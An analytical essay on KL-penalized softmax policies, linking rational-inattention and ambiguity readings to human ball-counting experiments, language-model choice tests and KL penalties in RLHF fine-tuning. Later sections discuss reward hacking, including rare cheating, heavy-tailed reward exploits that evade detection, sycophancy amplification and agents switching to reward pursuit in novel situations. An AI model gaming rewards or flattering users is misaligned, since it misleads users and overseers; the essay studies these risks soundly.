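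We could also tell the agent which action has the highest estimated utility and see whether it keeps randomizing. It should stop if it randomized because it hadn't finished comparing its options, but continue if it distrusts the estimates, since it has learned nothing about their accuracy. The message mustn't guarantee that the action is the best, because that would remove the ambiguity and either kind of agent would stop. An agent that makes errors in carrying out its choice would keep making them whichever message it received, so continued randomness doesn't by itself prove hedging.

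These tests are harder to apply to a trained AI policy, which may have no motive for randomizing. Training sets the probabilities, and a random number generator picks the action. Suppose developers give the agent a tool that takes the highest-scoring action, and then continue training with beta at 1. If the KL penalty applies to the final actions, with the same default as before, the agent still takes the drastic action 15% of the time. If the penalty applies only to the agent's own outputs, and the default uses the tool 10% of the time, the agent learns to use it 62% of the time and the total probability of the drastic action rises to 68%. The two agents differ only in where the developers applied the penalty, even though the first seems to refuse the correction and the second seems to welcome it.

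Turning off the random number generator isn't the same as offering a correction, because a system that always takes its most probable action would always take the routine one, which has the lowest utility of the three.

### A thousand runs

In 1,000 independent runs of the softmax policy, about 149 take the drastic action, and the number falls between 127 and 171 about 95% of the time. These figures are the same whether we interpret the randomness as a hedge or as a lack of attention. Whether spreading the choices protects anyone depends on how the harms from different runs combine.

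Suppose the drastic action is worth the same amount in every run, either 3 or −10, and nobody knows which. The table compares four ways of choosing.

| How the runs choose | Total if drastic is worth 3 | Total if drastic is worth −10 | Chance of at least one drastic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drastic | 3,000 | −10,000 | 100% |
| Independent softmax draws | About 630 | About −1,310 | Almost 100% |
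| One softmax draw for all runs | 0, 1,000 or 3,000 | 0, 1,000 or −10,000 | 15% |
| Always ambitious | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |

Independent draws protect someone who bears the total, such as an insurer or the developer, from the loss of 10,000. They also help if society can cope with, say, 200 drastic actions but not 1,000, because independent draws almost never exceed that limit, while a single shared draw exceeds it 15% of the time. But the person affected by a particular run still bears the full loss if that run takes the drastic action.

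If one drastic action is enough to cause a disaster, drawing independently in each run is almost as bad as always acting drastically. With a 15% chance of drastic action per run, even ten runs have an 80% chance of including at least one such action. A single draw shared by all the runs would keep the chance of disaster at 15%, and a rule that excluded the action would reduce it to zero.

Spreading choices across runs doesn't require randomness, either. If 1,000 agents face the two-state bet and the same state applies to all of them, a planner can assign 500 to A and 500 to B and win exactly 500 bets. If each agent flipped a coin instead, they would win about 500. Randomness helps when an opponent could otherwise learn which agent takes which bet and exploit it.

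That advantage disappears if the opponent can move after seeing the draw. A user who wants the drastic action from a softmax policy, and can rerun the system until it appears, is like Nature moving after the coin lands. With beta at 1, the user needs fewer than seven attempts on average.

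## Counting red and blue balls: choice tests on people and language models

People's choices between lotteries or vouchers don't show what they knew when they chose. Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, used a task in which participants can find the facts on the screen if they make the effort. The experimenters know the facts, so they can measure how often participants miss them and whether that changes when participants have more to gain.

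Each screen showed 100 balls, some red and some blue, in random positions. The number of red balls was the state of the world, and the payoff of each action depended on it. Most of the experiments had only two possible states, such as 49 or 51 red balls. The subjects, students at New York University and Columbia, knew in advance how likely each state was. They had no time limit, and hurrying didn't let them leave early because they had to stay until everyone in the session had finished. Anyone could have been right almost every time by counting the balls, but very few subjects counted them. Dean and Neligh therefore treat the mistakes as a sign that counting wasn't worth the effort.

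Each subject faced the same problem 50 to 75 times, with the balls rearranged each time. The results give the probability of each action in each state. The detailed figures below come from Dean and Neligh's 2018 draft, whose accuracy rates for the experiment on rewards match the published data.

### Two tests of costly attention

An observer can't see how much attention a person gave or how much effort it took. In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (2014; journal version 2015), Caplin and Dean found two conditions that choices must satisfy if people choose their attention optimally, however the effort depends on attention.

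One condition is that people choose the best action given what they have learned. To check this, the observer takes all the occasions on which someone chose a particular action and counts how often each state occurred. No other action should have had a higher average payoff on those occasions.

The other condition is that a person can't raise her total payoff by swapping attention between problems. Caplin and Dean give an example with two equally likely states. In one problem, a correct guess pays 10 in the first state and 20 in the second. In another, it pays 10 in either state. Suppose someone guesses correctly two thirds of the time in the first problem and three quarters of the time in the second. Her average payoffs are 10 and 7.5, or 17.5 in total. If she had guessed correctly three quarters of the time in the first problem and two thirds of the time in the second, they would have been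 11.25 and 6.67, or about 17.9 in total. This swap would have taken the same total effort, so no cost of attention can explain her choices.

Caplin and Dean also proved the converse, that if choices satisfy both conditions, some cost function explains them. The cost doesn't have to be mutual information, and it can be infinite beyond some limit, so a person can pass both tests without behaving anything like a softmax agent.

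### An option that makes another more popular

Dean and Neligh's first experiment used a design suggested by Matějka and McKay's model, in which adding an option can make the state worth investigating. Subjects earned points, each worth a 1% chance of winning $20. Because they earned chances rather than dollars, their expected utility was proportional to their points, even if they disliked risk.

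| Option | Payoff with 49 red balls | Payoff with 51 red balls |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 |
| B | 30 or 40 | 52 or 55 |
| C (second problem only) | 100 | 0 |

Without C, there is little reason to look at the balls. If B yields 40 or 55 points, knowing the state raises the average payoff by only 2.5 points over always taking A. With C available, knowing the state raises it by 27.5 points. Someone who investigates because of C will sometimes find 51 red balls and then take B.

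When there were 51 red balls, the 28 subjects chose B 28% of the time without C and 56% of the time with it. The increase was statistically significant for 39% of the subjects individually. Only seven subjects saw each version of B's payoffs, and in one version the increase was small and could have been due to chance.

This result rejects additive perturbed utility, the model in which Fudenberg and colleagues add a convex cost to each choice probability. At the agent's best policy, every option that it sometimes takes satisfies

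u(x) − c′(p(x)) = L

where c′ is the slope of the cost function and L is the same number for every option. Because c is convex, its slope rises with p(x), so p(x) can rise only if L falls. But a lower L would raise the probability of every other old option that the agent sometimes takes. The old probabilities already added up to one, so this is impossible. Adding an option can therefore never make an old one more popular.

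Fudenberg and colleagues' equivalence theorem shows that the model in which Nature picks adverse taste shocks makes the same predictions, so the data reject it too. Softmax with any fixed default fails for the same reason, whether the penalty represents mistakes, deliberation or an adversary. Rational inattention, in which the agent's overall choice frequencies adjust to the menu, is the version of the information-cost reading that the data do not reject.

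Hedging against ambiguity can also make an old option more popular, but an agent that hedges without learning anything can't tell the states apart, so it would choose B equally often in both. With the new option available, subjects chose B 27 percentage points more often when there were 51 red balls but only 2 points more often when there were 49, so they must have been looking at the balls more carefully. Someone who also doubted the announced odds could have behaved the same way, so the experiment doesn't rule out ambiguity aversion alongside costly attention.

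### Rewards and accuracy

In the second experiment, 52 subjects had to say whether there were 49 or 51 red balls. The two counts were equally likely, and a correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points towards a $40 prize.

With two equally likely states and symmetric payoffs, someone with a mutual-information cost should take each action half the time overall. The softmax rule then gives a simple formula for accuracy:

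log( accuracy / (1 − accuracy) ) = beta × reward

Accuracy at one reward level therefore determines accuracy at every other. For someone who is right 60% of the time at 40 points, the left-hand side is log 1.5, or 0.405, and beta is about 0.0101 per point. At 95 points the left-hand side should be 0.963, which means an accuracy of 72%. (An equation in the 2018 draft labels this beta as the cost of information, but it is the inverse of the cost.)

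The last column of the table applies the formula to the average accuracy at each reward level. If the model were right, every row would give the same price.

| Reward in points | Accuracy | Implied price of a nat, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 7 |
| 40 | 71% | 45 |
| 70 | 72% | 74 |
| 95 | 75% | 86 |

The implied information-cost parameter rises twelvefold. If it had stayed at the value implied by the first row, subjects would have been right 99.7% of the time at 40 points and almost never wrong at 95.

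Averages exaggerate this failure because people differ. Some subjects were right about half the time at any reward, and others were almost always right even for 5 points. Average accuracy in a group of these two types would rise slowly with the reward even if every member followed the model. But the failure also appears within individuals. In Dean and Neligh's 221 comparisons between pairs of reward levels for the same person, accuracy rose significantly too slowly in 66 and too fast in only 8.

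Subjects did much better on Caplin and Dean's two more general tests, with 81% showing no significant violation of either. In this experiment, the tests require only that people pick each answer more often when it is correct, and that accuracy not fall as the reward rises. Dean and Neligh counted only statistically significant violations, and small ones would be hard to detect with 50 answers per problem, so the 81% is weaker support than it may seem.

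Doubts about the odds don't explain the slow response. The payoffs were known exactly, and the problem was symmetric. In the model of Hansen, Miao and Xing, making either state more likely in such a problem doesn't lower the investor's expected payoff, so distrusting the announced odds doesn't change the investor's behavior.

A more plausible explanation is that people misjudge how much effort attention takes. In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) asked people how much they would pay to make a task easier. People would pay more when accurate answers earned more, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had judged the effort correctly. The mistake persisted despite experience and feedback.

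### Is attention a fixed budget?

If people had a fixed limit on information processing instead of a fixed price, their accuracy in the second experiment would have stayed the same at every reward. The implied price of a nat would have risen nineteenfold, in line with the reward. It actually rose twelvefold, which is closer to what a fixed limit predicts than to what a fixed price predicts, but fits neither.

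*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) develops a general test for fixed limits on attention. It checks whether people could have earned more in one problem by using the attention they gave another. When the prize was 5 points, subjects earned 3.34 points on average. They would have earned 3.55 if they had been as accurate as they were for 40 points. If their attention had a fixed limit, they would have been equally accurate for both prizes.

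This doesn't violate Caplin and Dean's swapping condition, because swapping the two accuracies would lose 1.6 points in the 40-point problem and gain only 0.21 in the other. Unlike the fixed-limit test, the swapping condition allows greater accuracy to take more effort.

Dean and Neligh's data reject a fixed limit, as do data from a task where people identified the most common shape on a screen and a Dewan and Neligh (2020) task where they counted dots. But when Dewan and Neligh had people judge the size of an angle, higher rewards made no clear difference. Caplin and colleagues suggest that people may already be judging angles as well as they can at low rewards. People can always count more accurately by taking longer, but looking at an angle for longer may not help much.

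The 2025 version of the capacity paper also reports that average choices in the shape task fail the swapping condition, so higher rewards didn't always go with higher accuracy. Costly attention therefore doesn't fully explain every task in which rewards matter.

An algorithm can show the same pattern as the ball-counters. Caplin, Martin and Marx trained an algorithm to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and varied the loss function. Its predictions passed both of Caplin and Dean's tests and failed the test for a fixed limit. The algorithm doesn't decide whether an X-ray is worth the effort, but training can produce the same relationship between incentives and accuracy, so passing these tests isn't evidence that a system weighs the effort of thinking.

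### Priors and neighbouring states

The third experiment varied how likely the states were. There were either 47 or 53 red balls, a correct answer paid $10, and the announced probability of 47 red balls was 50%, 60%, 75% or 85%.

The mutual-information model makes the unusual prediction that a moderate change in the prior affects how often someone gives each answer, but not how often each answer is right. Suppose she is right 80% of the time when the states are equally likely. If the probability of 47 rises to 75%, each answer should still be right 80% of the time, but she should now answer 47 about 92% of the time. If the probability rises to 85%, the prior alone is more reliable than her usual answer, so she should stop looking and always answer 47.

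The evidence from 54 subjects was mixed. Between 27% and 35% of those who should have stopped looking gave only the more likely answer, depending on the prior, compared with at most 13% of those who should have kept looking. In the second group, the reliability of answers changed significantly in only one of six comparisons. Subjects took the priors into account well enough that few violated the condition on choosing the best action.

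Distrust of the announced prior could explain why so many people kept looking. Someone who always answered 47 when its announced probability was 85% would do worse if 53 were more likely than announced. With theta at $10, the worst-case probability of 47 would be 68%, low enough for the person in the example to look at the balls again. Dean and Neligh mention a simpler possibility, that some subjects hadn't fully noticed the change in the prior. Some screens may also have been easy enough to be worth a look even when most weren't.

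In the fourth experiment, the number of red balls had between 8 and 20 possible values, or states, centred on 50. Subjects earned $10 for correctly saying whether the number of red balls was in the lower or upper half of the range. Under the mutual-information model, accuracy should be the same in every state, because all the states in one half have the same payoffs. How states are divided up doesn't matter in this model, much as dividing an action into copies doesn't matter under a KL penalty.

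The 23 subjects did better when the number of red balls was further from 50, as expected, since 60 is easier to tell from 50 than 51 is. Each ball further from 50 raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. This is a serious problem for the formula on either reading, because a softmax agent's choices depend only on its default and its payoffs. Dean and Neligh fit the results better with other cost functions that make neighbouring states harder to tell apart and allow a slower response to rewards.

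### What choices can't reveal

Choices put only loose limits on the cost of attention. If we treat the average subject in the second experiment as one person, raising accuracy from 67% to 71% must cost at least 0.2 points, or it would have been worth doing for a reward of 5. It can cost at most 1.6 points, because subjects did it for a reward of 40. The upper limit is eight times the lower one, and any cost between them fits the two choices equally well.

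Caplin and Dean also show that an observer can't test some natural assumptions about attention, for example that learning more never takes less effort than learning less. A person may have learned things that made no difference to her choice. Someone who counts every ball and someone who just notices that there are more red ones would give the same answer.

*Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* proves a broader limit on which models choice probabilities can distinguish. For a family of information costs that includes mutual information, any rational inattention model gives the same choice probabilities as some model in which an agent knows its options perfectly but has random noise in its utilities. Conversely, economists can interpret any standard random-utility model as a model of costly attention.

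In the three-action example with beta at 1, an agent with a uniform default and utilities of −0.11, −1.41 and −1.61 makes exactly the same choices as the original agent, whose default puts low probability on the drastic action. An observer who sees only these choices can't tell whether the agent dislikes the drastic action or likes it but rarely considers it.

The theorem doesn't contradict the experiment with options A, B and C, because the match holds for one problem at a time. Adding C changes how often an inattentive person takes B overall. A random-utility model could match the new choices only by giving B a different utility, even though B's payoffs haven't changed. To distinguish the models, an experimenter has to change the menu and know what should stay the same.

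### Language models as subjects

Researchers can give a language model the same choice thousands of times, which makes it easy to estimate choice probabilities. The results so far show how consistent the models are, but not why they make the choices they do.

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked four models to divide 100 points between two accounts, each equally likely to be the one that paid out. The exchange rates changed over 25 rounds. The researchers scored each model's consistency from 0 to 1, where 1 means that some utility function could explain all its choices. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 1.000, and two smaller models averaged 0.953 and 0.980. People in comparable experiments average between 0.88 and 0.98. Putting all 25 rounds in a single prompt made the two smaller models less consistent, so even this basic measure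 depends partly on how the questions are presented.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested 12 models on choices between investments with different average returns and risks. The models had to answer with a single token, without reasoning first. A language model uses a softmax to turn its scores for possible next tokens into probabilities, so its choices within any one prompt follow the logit rule by construction. This doesn't support either reading of a KL penalty, because the softmax is only how the model picks a token.

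The softmax doesn't guarantee that the scores stay the same when the prompt changes. Buchanan and Foster added a third investment with a lower return and a higher risk than the other two. The new option should not have changed the odds between the original two, but it did in every model. On their scale, 1 means that the odds didn't change, and 0.5 means that they changed by a factor of three. The models' averages ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for the smaller Llama 3.1, with GPT-4o at 0.30.

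These changes resemble the effect of adding option C, but they probably have a different cause. When Buchanan and Foster offered two identical investments, most of the models strongly favoured one label, and the models with the strongest bias tended to react most to the extra option. There was also no hidden state to investigate. Softmax with a fixed default rules out an option becoming more popular when another is added, but a change in the odds between two options doesn't mean that either became more popular.

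Newer models also depart from random utility. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash chose from 8,807 menus of Apple Watches. The test measures how far each model's choices are from those of a population of people with fixed rankings, and DeepSeek V4 Flash came closer. In such a population, adding a watch to a menu can never make another watch more popular. But its choices must also meet other conditions, so the overall distance doesn't show whether either model violated this one.

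Other experiments have tested for ambiguity aversion directly. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models chose between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and one with 50 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most of the models almost always chose the known urn, far more consistently than people do. Steering the models towards sadness moved two of them closer to ambiguity-neutral. These results are hard to interpret because Ellsberg's urns appear in many textbooks and articles. A model could have learned that people prefer the known urn without having any general tendency to avoid unknown odds.

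A less familiar test would help, such as the one Andrews (2026) suggests in *Revealed Rationality*, in which models divide money among several possible states of the world at changing prices. A theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito identifies exactly which choices fit subjective expected utility for an agent who has a single belief about the states and is risk-averse or risk-neutral. A researcher can apply the test without knowing that belief or the right answers.

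However, an agent with multiplier preferences would pass this test, because when the odds are unknown it chooses as a more risk-averse agent without doubts would. An agent that follows the max-min rule can fail the test, because its belief may change with the option it is considering.

The same problem affects evidence from people. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) found that people's choices fit expected utility just as well with unknown odds as with known ones. But there was more room for other theories when the odds were unknown, and individuals varied considerably. Someone with multiplier preferences could also make choices that fit expected utility in both settings while being more cautious when the odds are unknown.

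Andrews also cites evidence that language models violate the axioms of expected utility less often when they use more tokens to reason. This could reflect a limit on information processing, but a model can become more consistent without moving further from its default.

### An experiment on a trained model

To separate the two readings in a trained model, an experiment would have to vary the effort needed to work out the payoffs independently of how reliable the information about them is. Suppose a model has to choose among three unfamiliar actions, and each payoff is the sum of a long list of numbers. The experimenters first measure the default by asking the model to choose before showing it the lists. They then vary how many tokens it can use for reasoning, and whether the numbers come from a reliable source. The average error must be zero whether or not the source is reliable, so that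 the best estimate of each payoff stays the same.

The table shows what the three-action agent would do, starting from a 15% chance of taking the drastic action. It assumes that on the information-cost reading the extra reasoning would double beta, and that the unreliable source doubles the typical error. The last column is for an agent whose beta was fixed in training.

| Change | Information cost | Ambiguity | Fixed beta |
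|---|---|---|---|
| More reasoning | 72% | 15% | 15% |
| Less reliable source | 15% | 4% | 15% |
| Both | 72% | 4% | 15% |

About 115 runs per condition would distinguish 15% from 4% in four experiments out of five. The experimenters should shuffle the labels and the order of the actions, since Buchanan and Foster's results suggest these could matter more than the payoffs. The experiment should also include a version in which the model knows the odds of each possible error, to separate ambiguity aversion from a dislike of risk.

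A second task could test whether the model chooses what to learn. The experimenters could hide the state in a long document and offer options like A, B and C. If adding C made the model choose B more often only in the state where B has a higher payoff than A, the model must have read more carefully. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proposes using Caplin and Dean's two conditions to test whether a language-model agent is rationally inattentive. Those conditions would apply here too.

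Even a clear result wouldn't show that the KL penalty was responsible, because the model might already have avoided unreliable sources before the experimenters applied the penalty. A strong penalty would then preserve that tendency by keeping the model close to its default. To check, the experimenters could start with two versions of the same model, one trained to avoid unknown odds and one trained to seek them. This seems feasible, since Buchanan and Foster gave a model a chosen attitude to risk by fine-tuning it. The experimenters would then train both versions on the same rewards, with weak and strong KL penalties. If the penalty only preserves the default, strengthening it should keep the first version avoiding unknown odds and the second seeking them. If the penalty itself creates ambiguity aversion, strengthening it should make both versions more averse to unknown odds.

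## A language model fine-tuned with a KL penalty

Fine-tuning language models is the best-known practical use of the KL penalty. Developers choose the penalty's strength, so it does not measure a model's computing limits or its aversion to ambiguity about rewards. The two interpretations are still useful if they help predict how a model trained this way will behave.

### How the penalty enters training

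A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then usually train it on examples of good responses. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The language model then learns to maximize

average score from the reward model − (1/beta) KL(p, p0)

where p gives the probabilities of its possible responses to a prompt. The default, p0, is most often the model from the previous stage. It can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning, according to Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

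There are too many possible responses to compute the KL divergence exactly, so developers estimate it from samples. The model being trained writes a response, and both models then calculate how likely each token was. If the trained model gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the default gave it 0.05, that token adds log 10, or 2.3 nats. A token that has become less likely subtracts from the total. The average total over many responses estimates the KL divergence. Because these are all responses to training prompts, the penalty doesn't measure how close the two models are on other prompts.

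Some algorithms subtract the KL penalty from each response's reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) instead adds it to the training loss, which keeps it out of the calculation that compares the rewards of different responses. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects the estimate of the penalty because the sampled responses come from a slightly older version of the model.

Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, has the same objective but doesn't train a separate reward model. It treats (1/beta) log(p/p0) as a response's reward and adjusts p until these rewards fit people's choices. In Ortega and Lee's game, the adversary subtracts this same expression from an action's utility, and the two are equal up to a constant.

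Developers describe the penalty mainly as protection against errors in the reward model. Lambert writes that models trained too hard on a reward may repeat themselves, switch languages or produce nonsense, and that the penalty keeps a model close to a style its developers want to preserve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the default as both a language prior and a trust region. The book uses the penalty because the model might otherwise exploit reward errors, although its statement that the coefficient "prices movement" away from the default sounds like the information-cost reading.

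### Where developers have dropped it

According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty in 2026. In reasoning training, where a program can check whether an answer to a mathematics or coding problem is correct, many developers have removed the penalty, including those of Magistral, Skywork OR-1 and Open Reasoner Zero. Lambert attributes this to training runs becoming longer and rewards becoming harder to exploit. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) follows this practice and trains without a penalty.

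DeepSeek-V3.2's developers set the penalty's strength separately for each domain and found that a weak penalty, or none at all, could work better in mathematics. Other methods vary the strength during training. *FG-ExPO* (2026) weakens the penalty when the model gets most of a batch of questions wrong and strengthens it when the model gets them right. *REVA-PO* (2026), a method for writing chest X-ray reports, gives each response its own coefficient based on how well the response scored and how uncertain the default was.

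Even a very weak penalty can matter when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the default solves a problem by one valid method 30% of the time and by another 20% of the time, and fails otherwise. The softmax rule multiplies both valid methods' probabilities by the same factor, so as the penalty weakens, their shares approach 60% and 40%. With no penalty, any mixture of the two earns full reward, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. In the theoretical model of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training without a penalty collapses onto the valid strategy that was most likely at the start.

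Here the penalty is meant to preserve variety, which has little to do with limited computation or unreliable rewards. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests a third reading, in which training moves the model toward a target distribution. When rewards are correct-or-incorrect and the penalty approaches zero, that target is the default restricted to correct answers. Its KL divergence from the default is −log of the default's success rate, or 0.69 nats for a problem the default solves half the time and 6.9 nats for one it solves once in a thousand attempts.

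A model can stay close to its default even without the penalty. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that reinforcement learning tends to reach solutions closer to the original model than training on fixed examples does. They attribute this to the model learning from its own responses, which it already had some tendency to produce. They also found that the KL divergence on the new task predicted how much of its earlier skills the model forgot, with an R² of 0.96. Some closeness to the default is therefore a side effect of the training method, so an observer can't tell from closeness alone how strong a penalty was, or whether there was one.

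### What a few nats allow

The KL divergence puts a limit on how much training can change the probability of any kind of behavior. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) applies the chain rule to good and bad responses, which separates the change in their total probabilities from changes within each group. Changes within a group never reduce the divergence, so raising the probability of an event from a to b takes at least

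b log(b/a) + (1 − b) log( (1 − b)/(1 − a) )

nats, and takes exactly that if nothing else changes.

| Final probability | From one in 100 | From one in a million | From one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 1.06 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 6.2 | 9.7 |
| 100% | 4.6 | 13.8 | 20.7 |

These are small amounts by the standards of trained models. In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the models had budgets of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation. Ten nats is enough to raise an event's probability from one in a billion to one half, and 20 is enough to make a one-in-a-million event certain. Picking the best of 512 answers moves a policy about 5.2 nats, and Lambert notes that reinforcement learning usually moves a model much further.

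The size of the KL divergence doesn't show whether a change in the model is harmful. If a model learns to open every response with a harmless phrase that the default used one time in 20, that adds 3 nats to the divergence. A serious change can add much less. If one training prompt in a thousand gives the model an opportunity to cheat, and it goes from cheating once in a million opportunities to cheating every time, the average divergence over all prompts rises by only 0.014 nats.

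The penalty is weaker still against faults that the default already has. The 2026 paper *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that the softmax rule changes any behavior's average by exactly its covariance with exp(beta × reward) under the default, divided by Z. The behavior becomes more common whenever this covariance is positive, even if nobody meant to reward it.

Suppose half of the default's responses flatter the user, and the reward model scores flattering responses 0.5 points higher than the others. With beta at 5, the share of flattering responses rises to 92%, with a KL divergence from the default of only 0.42 nats. Lambert gives a real example of the problem. After an April 2025 update, GPT-4o praised a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. He suggests that preference data can reinforce such behavior by giving too much weight to being supportive.

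### Rare responses with enormous scores

The same formula explains why, as Kwa and colleagues showed, a policy can get a very high average score with almost no KL divergence when reward errors are heavy-tailed, without being any more useful than the default. Suppose a response's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the default. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. Raising their frequency to 1% requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats and adds about 15 points to the average score. If a policy instead produced scores above a million once in 100,000 responses, the average would rise by the same amount with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats.

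If the tail were light, with probability exp(−t) of exceeding t, each of these policies would be about 10 nats from the default. High scores would be so rare that producing even higher ones less often would gain nothing.

With heavy tails and a fixed penalty, the softmax formula has no solution, because Z is infinite and the model can always improve its penalized score. The result then depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both keep growing than that the divergence would shrink to zero. They are more worried about training with a fixed limit on KL, or with a coefficient that adjusts automatically to hold KL at a target. The model could then keep raising its score by making its rare exploits more extreme, while the quality of its other responses fell back towards the default's. A fixed limit keeps an agent's choices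 stable when the stakes rise, but it doesn't prevent this.

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post on the result, points out that such a policy would also be hard to detect because its exploits are so rare.

The theorem requires scores that can be arbitrarily high, so it doesn't apply to correct-or-incorrect rewards. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, a policy within 0.0003 nats of the default can't raise the average by more than about 0.012. Any model with a limit on response length also has a highest possible score, so the risk for real reward models depends on whether their scores grow fast enough over the range that training can reach. Tests by Kwa and colleagues on two open reward models mostly suggested that the scores don't grow that fast. Clipping the rewards would rule the problem out, but it can create new errors. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped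 rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

Light tails aren't enough to make the penalty safe. Kwa and colleagues' positive result also assumes that a response's error is independent of its true quality, and they give an example of what happens otherwise. Quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly, but its scores for those between −1 and 1 have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet if we keep only responses above a rising score threshold, nearly all of them turn out to be mediocre responses with lucky errors. Their average quality approaches 1 and never goes higher. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the mediocre responses, the better ones need less luck to pass.)

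They suspect that this kind of dependence explains the over-optimization that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured in 2022, when further training raised a reward model's scores while the true reward fell. Those reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism that doesn't need heavy tails. The reward model learns from limited data, so its estimates for unfamiliar responses are unreliable, and the policy moves towards the responses whose estimates are too high.

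### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues' objection is about the default, so it would apply even if the penalty worked perfectly. Developers want the model to behave much like people they trust, but they can only keep it close to another model that imitates people.

An agent can be close to the imitator without being close to the people it imitates. Suppose a person never takes some action, and a good imitator takes it one time in a thousand. Training the imitator minimizes the KL divergence of the person from the imitator, which here is only 0.001 nats. But an agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the person.

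Their theorem shows that the gap can be large in new situations. They consider an ideal imitator that gives some weight to every computable way a person might behave, with less weight for longer programs. For each program, there is another that behaves identically until some event happens for the first time, and then pursues reward. Both fit the data equally well, because the event has never happened. If the second program is 20 bits longer, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the first one's weight. An agent that switches to pursuing reward after the event then has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 13.9 nats, however long it keeps running. More data from trustworthy people doesn't remove the problem, because some simple events will always be new.

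Real language models only roughly resemble this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained a model to play a teacher talking to a student and rewarded it based on how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral, without any fine-tuning, played the student and also served as the default. They first tried a fixed penalty per token, but either the agent found a strategy with such a high reward that the penalty made no difference, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned. They then designed a network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the conversation.

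The agents with a KL budget of 20 nats learned to send empty replies. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral, which earned half of the maximum reward, and silence from the teacher usually led to silence from the student. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. After those, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so staying silent added almost nothing to the penalty. These agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty replies. The agents with 10 nats moved towards silence too, but less consistently, and their budget was too small for the switch to single spacing.

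GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the default's transcripts above those of the 20-nat agents 89% of the time and above those of the 10-nat agents 85% of the time. With the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations, and more frequent when the budget was 20 nats. A low divergence per token is therefore not reassuring, because a brief change in behavior can affect everything that follows.

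Cohen and colleagues argue that the default made silence much more likely than it would be with real teachers. If an agent stays within 10 nats of human behavior, anything it always does must be something people do in at least about one in 22,000 conversations, and they doubt that teachers respond to a student with repeated silence that often. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. The reward was also deliberately crude, and the conversation wasn't the kind of unprecedented situation the theorem describes. The experiment shows that an agent can find a simple, unwanted behavior within a modest KL budget, but it doesn't show that larger models would use a new situation to escape control.

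### What the coefficient says about the model

The KL penalty measures how far a trained model's behavior departs from the default's, not how much the model thinks. Like the chess player who spends an hour on a habitual move, a reasoning model can write 10,000 tokens in the default's usual way with a KL divergence of zero. The coefficient therefore doesn't predict how long a trained model will think or what it would do with more time. If it reflected a limit on thinking, developers would have to lower it when models got more time to think. Some did remove the penalty as training runs and reasoning grew longer, but that doesn't show that the coefficient reflected such a limit.

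The ambiguity reading explains more of what developers do. It implies that the penalty should be weaker where rewards are more reliable, which fits DeepSeek-V3.2's mathematics training and Lambert's account of reasoning models. But *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) does the reverse, using a KL penalty on questions with checkable answers and omitting it from the main experiments on questions without them. FG-ExPO doesn't fit either, because it adjusts the penalty to the model's success rate, which doesn't measure how reliable the reward is.

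This reading also gives a guarantee that developers can calculate without knowing why anyone chose the coefficient. Suppose training raises the average score by 2 points and moves the model 10 nats from the default. With beta at 5, the guaranteed average for errors in the robust set that Brekelmans and colleagues describe is the new average score minus 10/5, or 2 points. That equals the default's original average score, so the guarantee includes none of the apparent improvement.

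Neither reading implies that the trained model dislikes ambiguity. The training objective includes one score for each response and no information about how reliable that score is. A model could be careful with doubtful evidence if its rewards favored such care or if the default already behaved that way, but the KL penalty adds no separate incentive for it.

### When closeness to the default is safe

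A KL budget by itself offers almost no protection against a disaster that is only moderately unlikely under the default. A budget of 10 nats guarantees that an event's probability stays below 1% only if its default probability is at most about 10⁻⁴³⁷. A single string of text can be that improbable, and the best string in Kwa and colleagues' search had a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸² under the chat model. But a behavior such as deceiving a user can take countless forms, and its default probability is the sum of theirs.

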